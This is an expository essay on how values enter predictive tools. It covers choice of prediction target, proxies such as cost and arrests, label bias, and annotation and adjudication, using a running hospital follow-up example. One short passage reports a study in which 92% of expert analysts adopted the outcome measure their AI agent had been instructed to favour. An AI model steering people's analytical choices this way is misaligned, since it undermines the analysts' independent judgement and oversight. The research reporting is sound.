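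Johnson and Verdicchio don't mind if engineers on a team call some lines of code the part that protects people, but they object to such talk in public because it suggests that better code would solve the problem. The same worry applies to the hospital. Suppose the tool flags exactly the right patients, but the nurses phone between nine and five on weekdays, when patients who have gone back to work can't answer. Retraining the model wouldn't help those patients, but adding an evening shift would.

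Frank and Klincewicz make a related point about tools that predict reoffending. If a court used a magic eight ball to pick out future criminals, the ethics of predicting crime would need just as much attention, so the objection may be to the practice rather than the algorithm.

### Methods that promote values

So far the question has been how people's values get into a design. Ratti and Russo argue in *Science and Values* that a method can also promote certain values once people use it, whatever values led them to choose it.

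Ratti and Russo borrow part of the idea from the philosopher Hans Radder, who argued that a technology comes with a conditional obligation: if we want it to work, we ought to bring about the conditions under which it works. These often include how people behave. The follow-up tool works only if staff record diagnoses promptly and in the form the model requires. A hospital that wants the tool therefore has a reason to value tidy records, and to ask nurses for time they might have spent with patients. Because nobody is forced to meet the obligation, Ratti and Russo speak of promoting a value instead of causing it.

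Ratti and Russo's main example is again the prediction of reoffending. They start from two views of sentencing, one that it should give offenders what they deserve and the other that it should protect the public from future crimes. Machine-learning tools are judged by how well they predict, and predicting who will reoffend can help protect the public but doesn't establish what anyone deserves. A court that adopts such a tool has therefore framed sentencing as crime control, perhaps without noticing. When people then ask whether the tool is better than a judge, they mean better at predicting crime. Earlier critics had blamed particular inputs, such as family relationships or social class, but Ratti and Russo think the effect would remain whatever inputs the tool used.

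Their argument is about which purposes of punishment the tools are compatible with. They offer no evidence that judges who use these tools come to care less about desert, and they accept that judges may ignore the output. They may also be wrong to attribute the tools' connection with crime control to machine learning itself, when it comes from the choice to predict future crime. A machine-learning system predicts whatever labels its developers give it. If the developers asked a panel to rate how blameworthy each past offender was, they could train a model to predict the panel's ratings. That might be a dreadful idea, but the model's purpose would be desert and not crime control.

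With that correction, the argument fits the follow-up tool well. Before the hospital had the tool, a nurse might have phoned a dying man because he was frightened, even though the call would prevent nothing. If managers now judge follow-up care by how well the list predicts readmissions, such calls may start to look like a waste of time. A hospital could check whether this happens by comparing the calls its nurses made before and after it introduced the tool.

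### Where the parties really disagree

Some of this dispute is about the word "embodies". Pitt, van de Poel and Kroes, and Johnson and Verdicchio could all agree that the hospital's managers chose readmission out of concern for patients, that another choice would have sent the nurses to different people, and that the choice needs defending. They would still disagree about whether the program "embodies" the managers' concern, but the answer wouldn't change the order of patients on the list.

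Other disagreements do concern the tool. Suppose an engineer left the threshold at its default of 0.5 without thinking about it. For van de Poel and Kroes, the threshold embodies no value, because nobody designed it for anything. Kraemer and her co-authors would call it value-laden, because people who weighed missed patients against wasted calls differently would have reason to choose another threshold. Kraemer's test is the better guide for finding choices that need a defence, because a reviewer who looked only for intended values would not question the default.

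People also disagree about where to look for a remedy. Johnson and Verdicchio expect that rewriting the code will often fail to remove an unfair result, but it would remove one caused by the surname rule for breaking ties. The general disagreement doesn't have to be settled first, because the hospital can change the code and see whether the gap closes.

Even if Pitt is right that no artefact has values, the hospital's developers still have to choose between readmission and cost, decide how to label the patient who died at home, set a threshold, and judge what result is good enough. Under his neutrality thesis, the values in those choices belong to the developers, which if anything makes it harder for them to blame the algorithm.

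The thesis becomes misleading when people shorten it to "only the user matters." The nurse with the list decides much less than someone holding a knife, who chooses what to cut, because the developers have already settled what counts as risk and whose names she will see. She can phone the sixty patients well or badly, but she can't use the list to find the patient it left out.

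## How is the prediction target chosen, and what depends on it?

Before training software to pick out good applicants for a sales job, an employer has to decide what "good" means, because nobody has recorded how good past employees were. The employer may want personable people, but that quality is hard to define and harder to measure. The company already has sales figures, so if the employer decides that a good employee is one who sells a lot, the software can predict each applicant's future sales. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use this example to introduce problem formulation, the work of turning a vague aim into something a model can predict.

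The choice of target can affect who gets the job even if the model predicts that target very well. High sales may be more common in one group of applicants than in another. The company's records may be less accurate for some groups, which researchers call label bias. The available data may also make the target harder to predict for one group, so the model makes more mistakes about its members.

Label bias is particularly hard to notice because developers usually test a model on labels from the same source as the training labels. Suppose a company trains a model on supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors have always marked women down. A model that marks women down by the same amount will do well in testing.

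### Does the target measure what people care about?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. The idea comes from psychological testing, where a psychologist can see a patient's answers to a questionnaire but can't observe depression directly. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies the idea to predictive tools.

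One of Coston's examples is benefit fraud, which depends on what a claimant intended. Official records don't show intent, so the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy. This proxy includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, so even a model that predicted inaccuracies perfectly could flag for investigation a pensioner who had misread the form.

A measure can also capture something other than the intended concept, which psychologists call a lack of discriminant validity. Many people with depression also have anxiety or chronic pain. A program meant to detect depression might mostly detect pain, and doctors who relied on it could give patients the wrong treatment.

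Accuracy figures that only compare the model's output with the proxy don't reveal either fault. Construct validity is a better standard, but it doesn't settle what the concept means, so the two nurses who disagreed about the meaning of "need" could also disagree about whether the same target is valid.

### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas studied how companies choose targets in practice. For six months in 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, conducted more than fifty interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. Their main case is a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit or a short credit history, and sold these details, known in the trade as leads, to car dealers.

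CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some of his colleagues thought quality depended on a person's salary, while others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on "financeability", or how likely the person was to get finance from that dealer. Dealers had different rules for approving finance, and the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

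To train a model for this, the team needed records of dealers' past decisions, but it had few because dealers gained little by reporting them to CarCorp. The team used credit scores as a substitute, since dealers rely on them heavily. But the law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. It had only approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, and it hoped to predict the rest. Its suppliers also used different ranges, so one might report 476–525 where another reported 451–500.

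Market analysis and word of mouth in the business then suggested that people with credit scores above 500 were much more likely to get finance. The team could therefore ignore most of the differences between score ranges and sort people into two classes, with a good lead now defined as a person with a score above 500.

Even this simpler target was too hard to predict. Many people were in the 476–525 range, so the data didn't show which side of the line they were on, and the best models separated them only slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but decided against the expense because the data scientist couldn't tell whether the data would help before they had it. Two months later the company halted the project for lack of progress. The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst blamed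 the problem itself, since nearly everyone in CarCorp's records had weak credit, for thousands of reasons that the data didn't capture.

The team never explicitly debated the ethics of its targets. It changed them because of missing data, legal limits and cost, but each version would have treated borrowers differently. A model that matched people to dealers would have given nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, though it would also have learned any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. A cut-off at 500 would have shut out people whom some dealer might have accepted. Yet it might also have led dealers to consider customers unlike the ones they had financed before. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is plainly fairer. (CarCorp never finished a model, so nobody knows how large these effects would have been.)

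This was one project at one firm, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects there. The team's motives were practical, but a borrower with a score of 490 could still fairly ask why CarCorp set the cutoff at 500.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The classic case of a badly chosen target comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, much as the follow-up tool does. By industry estimates, American organisations apply tools like it to about 200 million people a year. The health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, an assumption the two nurses disagreed about.

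Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores and medical records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

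The developers had left race out of the model, and the gap came from the label, each patient's total medical spending over the year. The tool predicted spending fairly evenly for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below a White patient who is just as ill.

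The lower spending has several likely causes. Even people with insurance may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some patients face discrimination or distrust the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

They ran a simulation to estimate how many patients the tool had passed over. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could have reproduced this list exactly, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real tool has to predict.

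In a second experiment, closer to the choice that developers face, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, but with different labels. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. They tested the models on patients held back from training. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

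| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find, but all were of some use for the other targets. The proportion of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A manager who looked only at the first three columns of figures would miss this difference and might think the choice of label mattered fairly little.

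Doctors made the final decisions about who joined the programme but corrected little of the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, the Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. Working with Obermeyer's team, the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the sample and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

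The measure of illness is also imperfect, because chronic conditions appear in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed them, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. But the blood tests and blood-pressure readings showed a gap in the same direction. If doctors had missed more illness among the Black patients, the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

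### Arrest instead of offending

Nobody has a record of every crime, so developers of tools that predict reoffending train them on arrests or convictions, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

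They show that, with a proxy like this, giving a model more information can make it worse. For example, two men might each have three past arrests. The first lives where the police make an arrest for every second offence, so he has probably committed about six offences. The second lives where they make one for every sixth, so he has probably committed about eighteen. Yet a model trained on arrests will tend to give the first man a higher score once it includes his neighbourhood, because the police are more likely to catch him if he offends again. The police would arrest both men equally often if each kept offending at his past rate, but past behaviour only partly predicts future behaviour, so the expected difference in offending shrinks while the difference in policing remains. Adding the neighbourhood therefore improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of offending, provided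 that the neighbourhood itself has little effect on whether people offend.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general result. Let Y be the true outcome (offending), Y′ the proxy (arrest), X the information already in the model and Z a further piece of information. Suppose that, among people with the same X, a higher Z goes with more arrests but less offending, or the reverse. Let Ŷ(X) be the best prediction of the proxy from X alone, and Ŷ(X, Z) the best prediction of it from both. If the second prediction changes in a straight line with Z, then

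E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] ≤ E[(Ŷ(X, Z) − Y)²]

Leaving Z out does not increase the average squared error in predicting offending. If arrests differed from offences only by random noise, the usual advice to include more data would hold.

A developer can calculate how a possible input, such as location, is related to arrests, but not how it is related to offences that nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate the offending. Whether a model should include location therefore depended on how they assumed location was related to crime. That assumption is about a matter of fact, even though no one can check it directly.

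### Several defensible targets, different people

*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which no target is obviously the right one. An employer could predict an applicant's sales, how well the applicant will work with colleagues, or whether customers will enjoy dealing with the applicant. Even a lender who only wants to predict default has to decide how many months of missed payments count as default.

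Their work builds on research into predictive multiplicity, which usually starts from a single target. A researcher finds the model h₀ with the smallest loss L and then considers every model h whose loss is within a small margin ε of it:

L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε

By the usual standard, these models are about equally good, but they can disagree about individuals. Watson-Daniels and colleagues add the condition that only a fixed number of people, κ, can receive the benefit. One of their measures is the proportion of people in h₀'s top κ whom at least one of the other models would leave out of its own top κ. For the follow-up tool, κ is 60. If 15 of the 60 patients would each be left out by at least one other model, the measure is 15/60, or 25%.

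They then let the target vary too, adding models that predict other reasonable targets or combinations of them. They tried this on the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Changing the target could produce considerably more disagreement about who is selected than switching between near-optimal models for one target. A hospital team that spends its time comparing models of readmission may therefore be overlooking the choice of target, which could matter more to patients.

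Watson-Daniels and colleagues also suggest that when several targets are equally defensible, an organisation can choose the one, or the mixture, that produces the smallest gap between groups.

Rules written without any software can combine several aims. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the priority categories for housing vouchers. The categories reflected old ideas about who counts as the "deserving poor", as well as health needs and ties to the local community. Anyone replacing such rules with a single prediction would have to drop some aims or decide how much each counts.

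### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston proposes a statistical test that developers can run before a tool goes into use. They name one or more permissible proxies for what they want to predict, and an impermissible proxy, which is an outcome the tool shouldn't be predicting. They recalibrate the tool's scores separately for each outcome, to turn them into suitable probabilities for that outcome, and then compare the errors on new cases. The tool passes if it predicts the impermissible outcome worse than the permissible ones, by more than chance would explain. Any other result is inconclusive, because the tool may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

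Coston tried the test on a model that uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether American law students will get above-median grades in their first year. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three proxies for 45.7% of the students. It did not pass for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91% of them. A version whose training was designed to remove information about race did not pass for race either.

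The 91% figure can be misleading because the dataset records 93% of the students as white. A model that gave every student the same score would, after recalibration, give each of them a 93% chance of being white and about a 50% chance of good first-year grades. Race would then look easier to predict than those grades for every white student, even though the scores contained no information about individual students.

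Another of Coston's figures is better evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on how common each group is. The model was trained to predict grades, but it was much better at separating students by race. Given one white and one non-white student, it scored the white student higher 89% of the time. Given one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, it scored the first higher only 63% of the time.

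Developers still have to decide which outcomes are permissible. For law school, the objection to predicting race is moral. For a depression tool, the objection to predicting anxiety is that the two conditions may need different treatment. A tool can also pass although its permissible proxy is a poor one, as Coston warns about re-arrest. (Coston could not establish that COMPAS, a commercial score of reoffending risk, predicts re-arrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25.)

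### When a language model writes the code

Analysts increasingly use general-purpose language models to build predictive tools, and the language model may then determine what the tool predicts. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would avoid one mistake that arises because past decisions affect recorded outcomes.

The follow-up tool faces the same problem, since successful calls make frail patients look low-risk in later records. To decide whom to phone, the hospital needs to estimate

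E[Y(0) | X]

where X is what it knows about a patient and Y(0) is what would happen if nobody called. A model trained on everyone's recorded outcomes estimates E[Y | X] instead, which is the patient's risk under the old pattern of calls. One remedy is to train only on patients who got no call. This works if the records contain enough similar patients without a call, and if the nurses' choice among similar patients was unrelated to how those patients would have fared without one.

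Zhang and Coston asked models to write code for three tasks: screening child-welfare reports, enrolling patients in extra care, and enrolling people in job training. They varied the amount of guidance and collected 9,240 responses. Without a hint, the six models tested in August 2026 used a suitable method in none of the child-welfare or healthcare responses and 20% of the employment responses. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 23% of the child-welfare responses, 2% of the healthcare responses and 78% of the employment responses. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because researchers who study cause and effect have written so much about the employment dataset.

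A little context in the prompt greatly improved the code. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how the intervention affected outcomes and how people would use the predictions, the newer models produced suitable code at least 99% of the time. Without this context, their explanations were often better than their code. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the text mentioned the effect of past decisions but the code did not account for it.

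The experiment did not test whether language models would reject a bad proxy. In the healthcare setting, the outcome was always cost, so a response that ranked patients by expected spending could count as correct. We also can't assume that the human analyst would object. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

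Zhang and Coston also had to choose an aim before they could mark any code as right or wrong. A job-training scheme could prioritise the people with the poorest prospects or those who would gain most from the training. Zhang and Coston assumed the scheme would serve people with the lowest expected earnings. If they had assumed the other aim, the same code would have estimated the wrong quantity.

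### Is a bad proxy only a technical error?

An engineer could object that a bad proxy is just a measurement error, which better measurement would fix. A thermometer that reads two degrees low doesn't express a value judgement, and perhaps a health tool that measures illness badly doesn't either.

For many proxies, choosing a better target is a technical question, because everyone involved can share an aim and evidence can show which target serves it better. If a hospital wants extra care to go to its sickest patients, illness is a better target than spending, and people with very different politics could agree on that after seeing Obermeyer's figures. The same applies to a fraud model that counts honest mistakes as fraud, or to a follow-up model trained on patients whom nurses had already helped. Professional knowledge can settle these choices, and treating them as moral disputes would only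 delay fixing the target.

Total cost is a doubtful target even for a manager who cares only about saving money, because some patients need expensive treatment whatever a nurse does, and enrolling them in an extra-care programme saves nothing. Obermeyer and colleagues report that such programmes don't reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so avoidable cost is a more sensible target for such a manager.

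Better measurement doesn't settle whether a model should predict avoidable cost or chronic conditions. A manager who wants to prevent emergencies has good reason to predict avoidable cost, while a doctor who wants steady care for the sickest patients has good reason to predict chronic conditions. Black patients made up 21.0% of the top group under the avoidable-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The models were trained for different purposes, so neither was a failed attempt to measure the other's target.

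A target can also be valid and still serve an objectionable aim. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how far a discount will sway each applicant. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship meant for one poor student among four wealthier ones, who will pay the rest of the fees if a discount persuades them to come. The university gains an extra $240,000 over four years. Someone who objects to this practice won't be satisfied by a more accurate estimate of how applicants respond to discounts.

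One way to tell a measurement problem from a value judgement is to imagine perfect records. If a court had a complete list of offences, nobody trying to predict offending would use arrests as a substitute. The gap between arrests and offending is therefore a measurement problem, though a severe one, since no such list exists. But the court would still have to make a value judgement about whether shoplifting should count as much as assault. According to Liu and colleagues, American pretrial tools aim to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. These are different reasons for jailing someone who hasn't been convicted, and perfect records of both wouldn't show how to weigh them.

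A single choice of label can involve both kinds of problem. When the manufacturer of the healthcare tool replaced cost with a mixture of health and cost, it corrected most of a serious error. It also had to decide how much weight to give cost relative to health, which it couldn't have settled by keeping better records of either.

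## Do labels record facts or judgements?

Some labels record events that a clerk can look up, such as a patient's return to hospital within thirty days. Many narrow tools have no such event to learn from, so someone has to decide what each scan, photograph or comment shows, and that decision becomes the label. Engineers call this work annotation and the people who do it annotators.

If annotators' answers depend on what they think matters as well as on the facts, the training data contains value judgements beyond the choice of target. The tool's users will probably never see these judgements.

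### From categories to ground truth

Annotation usually has five steps, and someone makes a decision at each of them.

Labelling first requires a set of categories. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, many clinics use an international scale with five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Teams without an established scale have to invent their own categories. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes annotators at a firm in Buenos Aires who had to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station. They started with five categories, added more as they watched, and wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. They couldn't answer these questions from the footage, because the answers depended on what the client wanted the counts for.

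Annotators then need written guidelines on how to apply the categories. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, concludes that guidelines must state whether to mark implied evaluations as well as explicit ones. Its researchers couldn't tell which kind their annotators had responded to. In medicine, a single number in the guidelines can determine who needs a referral. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, treated fatty deposits near the centre of the retina as a sign of macular oedema, a swelling that threatens sight. Deposits counted if they were within two disc diameters of the centre in one image set, and within one in another (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). A patient with a deposit at one and a half disc diameters would need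 a referral only under the first definition.

The team then chooses the annotators and may give their votes different weights. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), a study of stroke records, six people voted on cases where an AI system and non-expert staff disagreed. Two senior physicians had a weight of 0.7 each, a fourth-year medical student 0.4, a second-year student 0.2 and two first-year students 0.1 each. When the physicians agreed, they outvoted all the students by 1.4 to 0.8. If they split on a yes-or-no question, and the fourth-year student sided with one and the other three students with the other, the vote would be tied at 1.1 each. Experience is a good reason to give physicians more weight, but it doesn't determine whether that weight should be 0.7 or 0.6.

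The fourth step is to decide what happens when annotators disagree. The team can take a majority vote, ask someone senior, have the annotators talk until they agree, or keep all the answers.

Finally, the team releases the labels as ground truth, usually with one label per item, which hides the earlier decisions. Only a small but growing number of datasets include each annotator's own labels, according to *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026). If a model scores 94% accuracy against the released labels, it usually agrees with the combined answers of particular annotators working under particular guidelines. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean the model matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

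### Three graders and a hundred scans

In a hypothetical dataset, three graders read the same 100 scans for signs of a disease. The first flags 30 of them. The second flags 20 of those 30, and the third flags 10 of those 20. If a flag from any grader makes a scan positive, the dataset has 30 positive scans. A majority rule gives 20, and a rule that requires unanimity gives 10.

These graders agree completely about which scans look worst and differ only on how bad a scan must look to be labelled positive. The any-grader rule therefore reproduces the strictest grader's labels, the majority rule reproduces the middle grader's, and the unanimity rule reproduces the most lenient grader's. A dataset's documentation might describe any of these sets of labels as the consensus of three experts.

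The best evidence for choosing between the rules would come from finding out which patients were ill. Suppose the hospital follows up all 100 and finds the disease in nine of the ten patients whom all three graders flagged, five of the ten whom two flagged, one of the ten whom only the strictest flagged, and none of the other 70.

| Rule for a positive label | Positive scans | Ill patients labelled positive | Healthy patients labelled positive | Ill patients labelled negative |
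|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any grader | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Majority | 20 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Unanimity | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6 |

The any-grader rule makes 15 mistakes, while the majority and unanimity rules make seven each. The majority rule labels six healthy patients as ill and one ill patient as healthy. The unanimity rule labels one healthy patient as ill and six ill patients as healthy. Choosing between these two rules requires a judgement about which kind of mistake is worse, and evidence about the patients can't settle that. Someone who thinks a missed disease is twenty times worse than a false alarm should prefer the any-grader rule, despite its 15 mistakes.

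A hospital with complete follow-up would use it as the label instead of a vote, so the vote is a substitute for something the hospital doesn't know. Following up a sample of patients could still help the team choose a rule, although patients whose scans nobody flagged may never get the test that would show they were ill. For other tasks, such as judging whether a comment is sexist, nothing that happens later will show whether the label was right.

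The engineer could also avoid choosing a rule and label each scan with the fraction of graders who flagged it (1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0). Researchers call these soft labels. They keep information that all three rules discard, and they postpone the judgement about how to weigh mistakes until someone sets the tool's threshold. This is often sensible, but soft labels still count every grader equally, and a fraction of votes isn't a probability of disease. In the example, when a third of the graders flagged a scan, the patient had only a 10% chance of being ill.

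Experts rarely differ only in strictness. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether chatbot responses to health questions met written criteria. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but differences in their general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

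Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree. They disagreed no more than usual when the medical knowledge itself was uncertain. A team can therefore probably reduce some disagreement by giving its experts fuller information, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that such gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

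### What can experts settle by talking?

Krause and colleagues compared voting with discussion as ways to resolve disagreements between graders. Three retina specialists graded retinal photographs independently, then discussed every image on which they had differed until they reached a consensus. They agreed that 210 of the 1,813 images clear enough to grade showed moderate retinopathy or worse. Working alone, each specialist had found between 74% and 82% of these. A majority vote of their original grades found 88%, missing 25 images. The specialists rarely graded an image as moderate or worse when the consensus grade was milder.

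To find out what causes such gaps, a specialist also reviewed 193 images on which the majority vote of three other eye doctors differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the doctors had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In 20%, the difficulty was telling real damage from an artefact, such as dust on the lens. These are disagreements about facts, such as whether a vessel has a bulge, and a colleague who points to the bulge can usually settle the matter.

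The specialists also found images that the grading scale didn't clearly classify. When a photograph showed many haemorrhages, for example, they could agree on what was there and still differ on whether to call it moderate or severe. They resolved many of these cases by agreeing on more precise definitions within the traditional ones. Those definitions are a convention, unlike the discovery of a missed bulge. The convention might be a very good one, and evidence about which patients later lose their sight could support it, but Krause and colleagues compared grades only with other grades.

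Better labels also changed how much progress the engineers could see. They measured each model by the probability that it scores a diseased image higher than a healthy one. Against the majority vote, this probability rose from 0.952 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one. Against the consensus, it rose from 0.942 to 0.986. Resolving disagreements this way, which researchers call adjudication, was also practical because few images needed it. The team trained the model on over 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and, apart from the images for the final test, adjudicated only the 3,737 it used to choose the model's settings.

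When three people talk until they agree, their consensus can't show whether another panel would have reached the same one. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had adjudicators work separately. Annotators first checked chatbot responses to medical questions for factual errors, section by section. GPT-5 then looked for errors that the annotators might have missed. Finally, the adjudicators, who were medical experts and professional fact-checkers, reviewed 834 sections with some sign of an error.

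The adjudicators decided that most of these sections did contain errors, including many sections that every annotator had passed. But when two adjudicators saw the same section, pairs of medical experts disagreed 19% of the time and pairs of fact-checkers 33%. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat adjudication as another perspective on the data, not as the final truth.

### Seeing a feature and finding a violation

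A team could try to keep value judgements out of its labels by asking annotators only about observable features. For a building's pet policy, for instance, annotators would say whether a dog is large, and software would apply the rule against large dogs.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether a rule has been broken. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a set of guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 online workers labelled every item in each of two conditions.

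Workers in the descriptive condition said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker marked any feature as present. Workers in the normative condition read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive answers produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the descriptive workers hadn't known what their answers were for. They told another group the purpose, for example that they were assessing clothes for an office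 or school, and the gap remained.

Models trained on descriptive labels classified more items as violations than people did, and they predicted people's verdicts less accurately than models trained on those verdicts. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are passing judgement. Calling a medium-sized dog large is harmless, but wrongly finding that its owner broke the rules could hurt somebody. The experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the normative labels contain a value judgement about which mistake is worse, which nobody asked the workers to make. The descriptive labels aren't a neutral application of the rule either, because they reflect what people mean by "large" when nothing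 depends on the answer.

For tools that judge people, Balagopalan and colleagues recommend normative labels, since the point of such a tool is to decide as people would. A landlord might reply that he wants his rule applied as written, without leniency from strangers on the internet. If the rule bans dogs over 20 kilograms, he has a point, and a set of scales would serve him better than annotators. But if it bans "large" dogs, somebody has to decide where large begins. (These were invented rules and workers from one platform, and trained inspectors might show a smaller gap, or a different one.)

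The hospital could easily make the same mistake with its follow-up tool. If the managers used nurses' opinions of old cases as labels instead of readmission, they could ask whether each patient was frail or whether each patient should have had a call. A nurse who calls a patient frail hasn't said that he should get one of sixty calls. If the managers treat her label as a recommendation to call him, they add a judgement she didn't make.

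### The doctor's grade and the patient's pain

Experts can agree and still leave out something that matters. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago among white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report much worse knee pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, causes the extra pain.

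Emma Pierson and colleagues investigated this in a 2021 experiment that *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses as its case study. They trained a model to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported, instead of the grade a radiologist had given. They developed the model on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

In the test group, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on the pain scale than other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap only to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the model's score reduced it to 6.1. The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of pain that the grade leaves out. Training a model to copy the radiologists would not have rewarded it for detecting these signs.

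The model's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Image models can also learn from irrelevant clues. Dartmouth Health describes a later study in which models used knee X-rays from the same research project to "predict" whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) gives scores of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, on the same measure that Krause and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing. Knee X-rays don't show what people eat or drink, so the models must have used something else, such as differences between X-ray machines. Pierson's team found that its model still predicted pain within racial and income groups, and found no evidence that the model relied on image artefacts. But the team couldn't establish which features of the knee the model was using.

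A surgeon deciding whom to operate on has reason to care about both visible damage and pain, so neither label is simply the correct one. The radiologists may have graded the visible damage perfectly well, and patients are the best authority on their own pain, even if they don't all use a pain scale in the same way. In a simulation, Pierson's team replaced the radiologists' grade with the model's score while keeping the number of knees classed as severe the same. The proportion of Black patients' knees that would qualify for possible surgery rose from 11% to 22%. Nobody knows whether those patients would benefit, because no surgeon acted on the scores. But someone who relies only on the radiologists' grade has decided, perhaps without thinking about it, to disregard the patient's pain.

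### Is disagreement noise?

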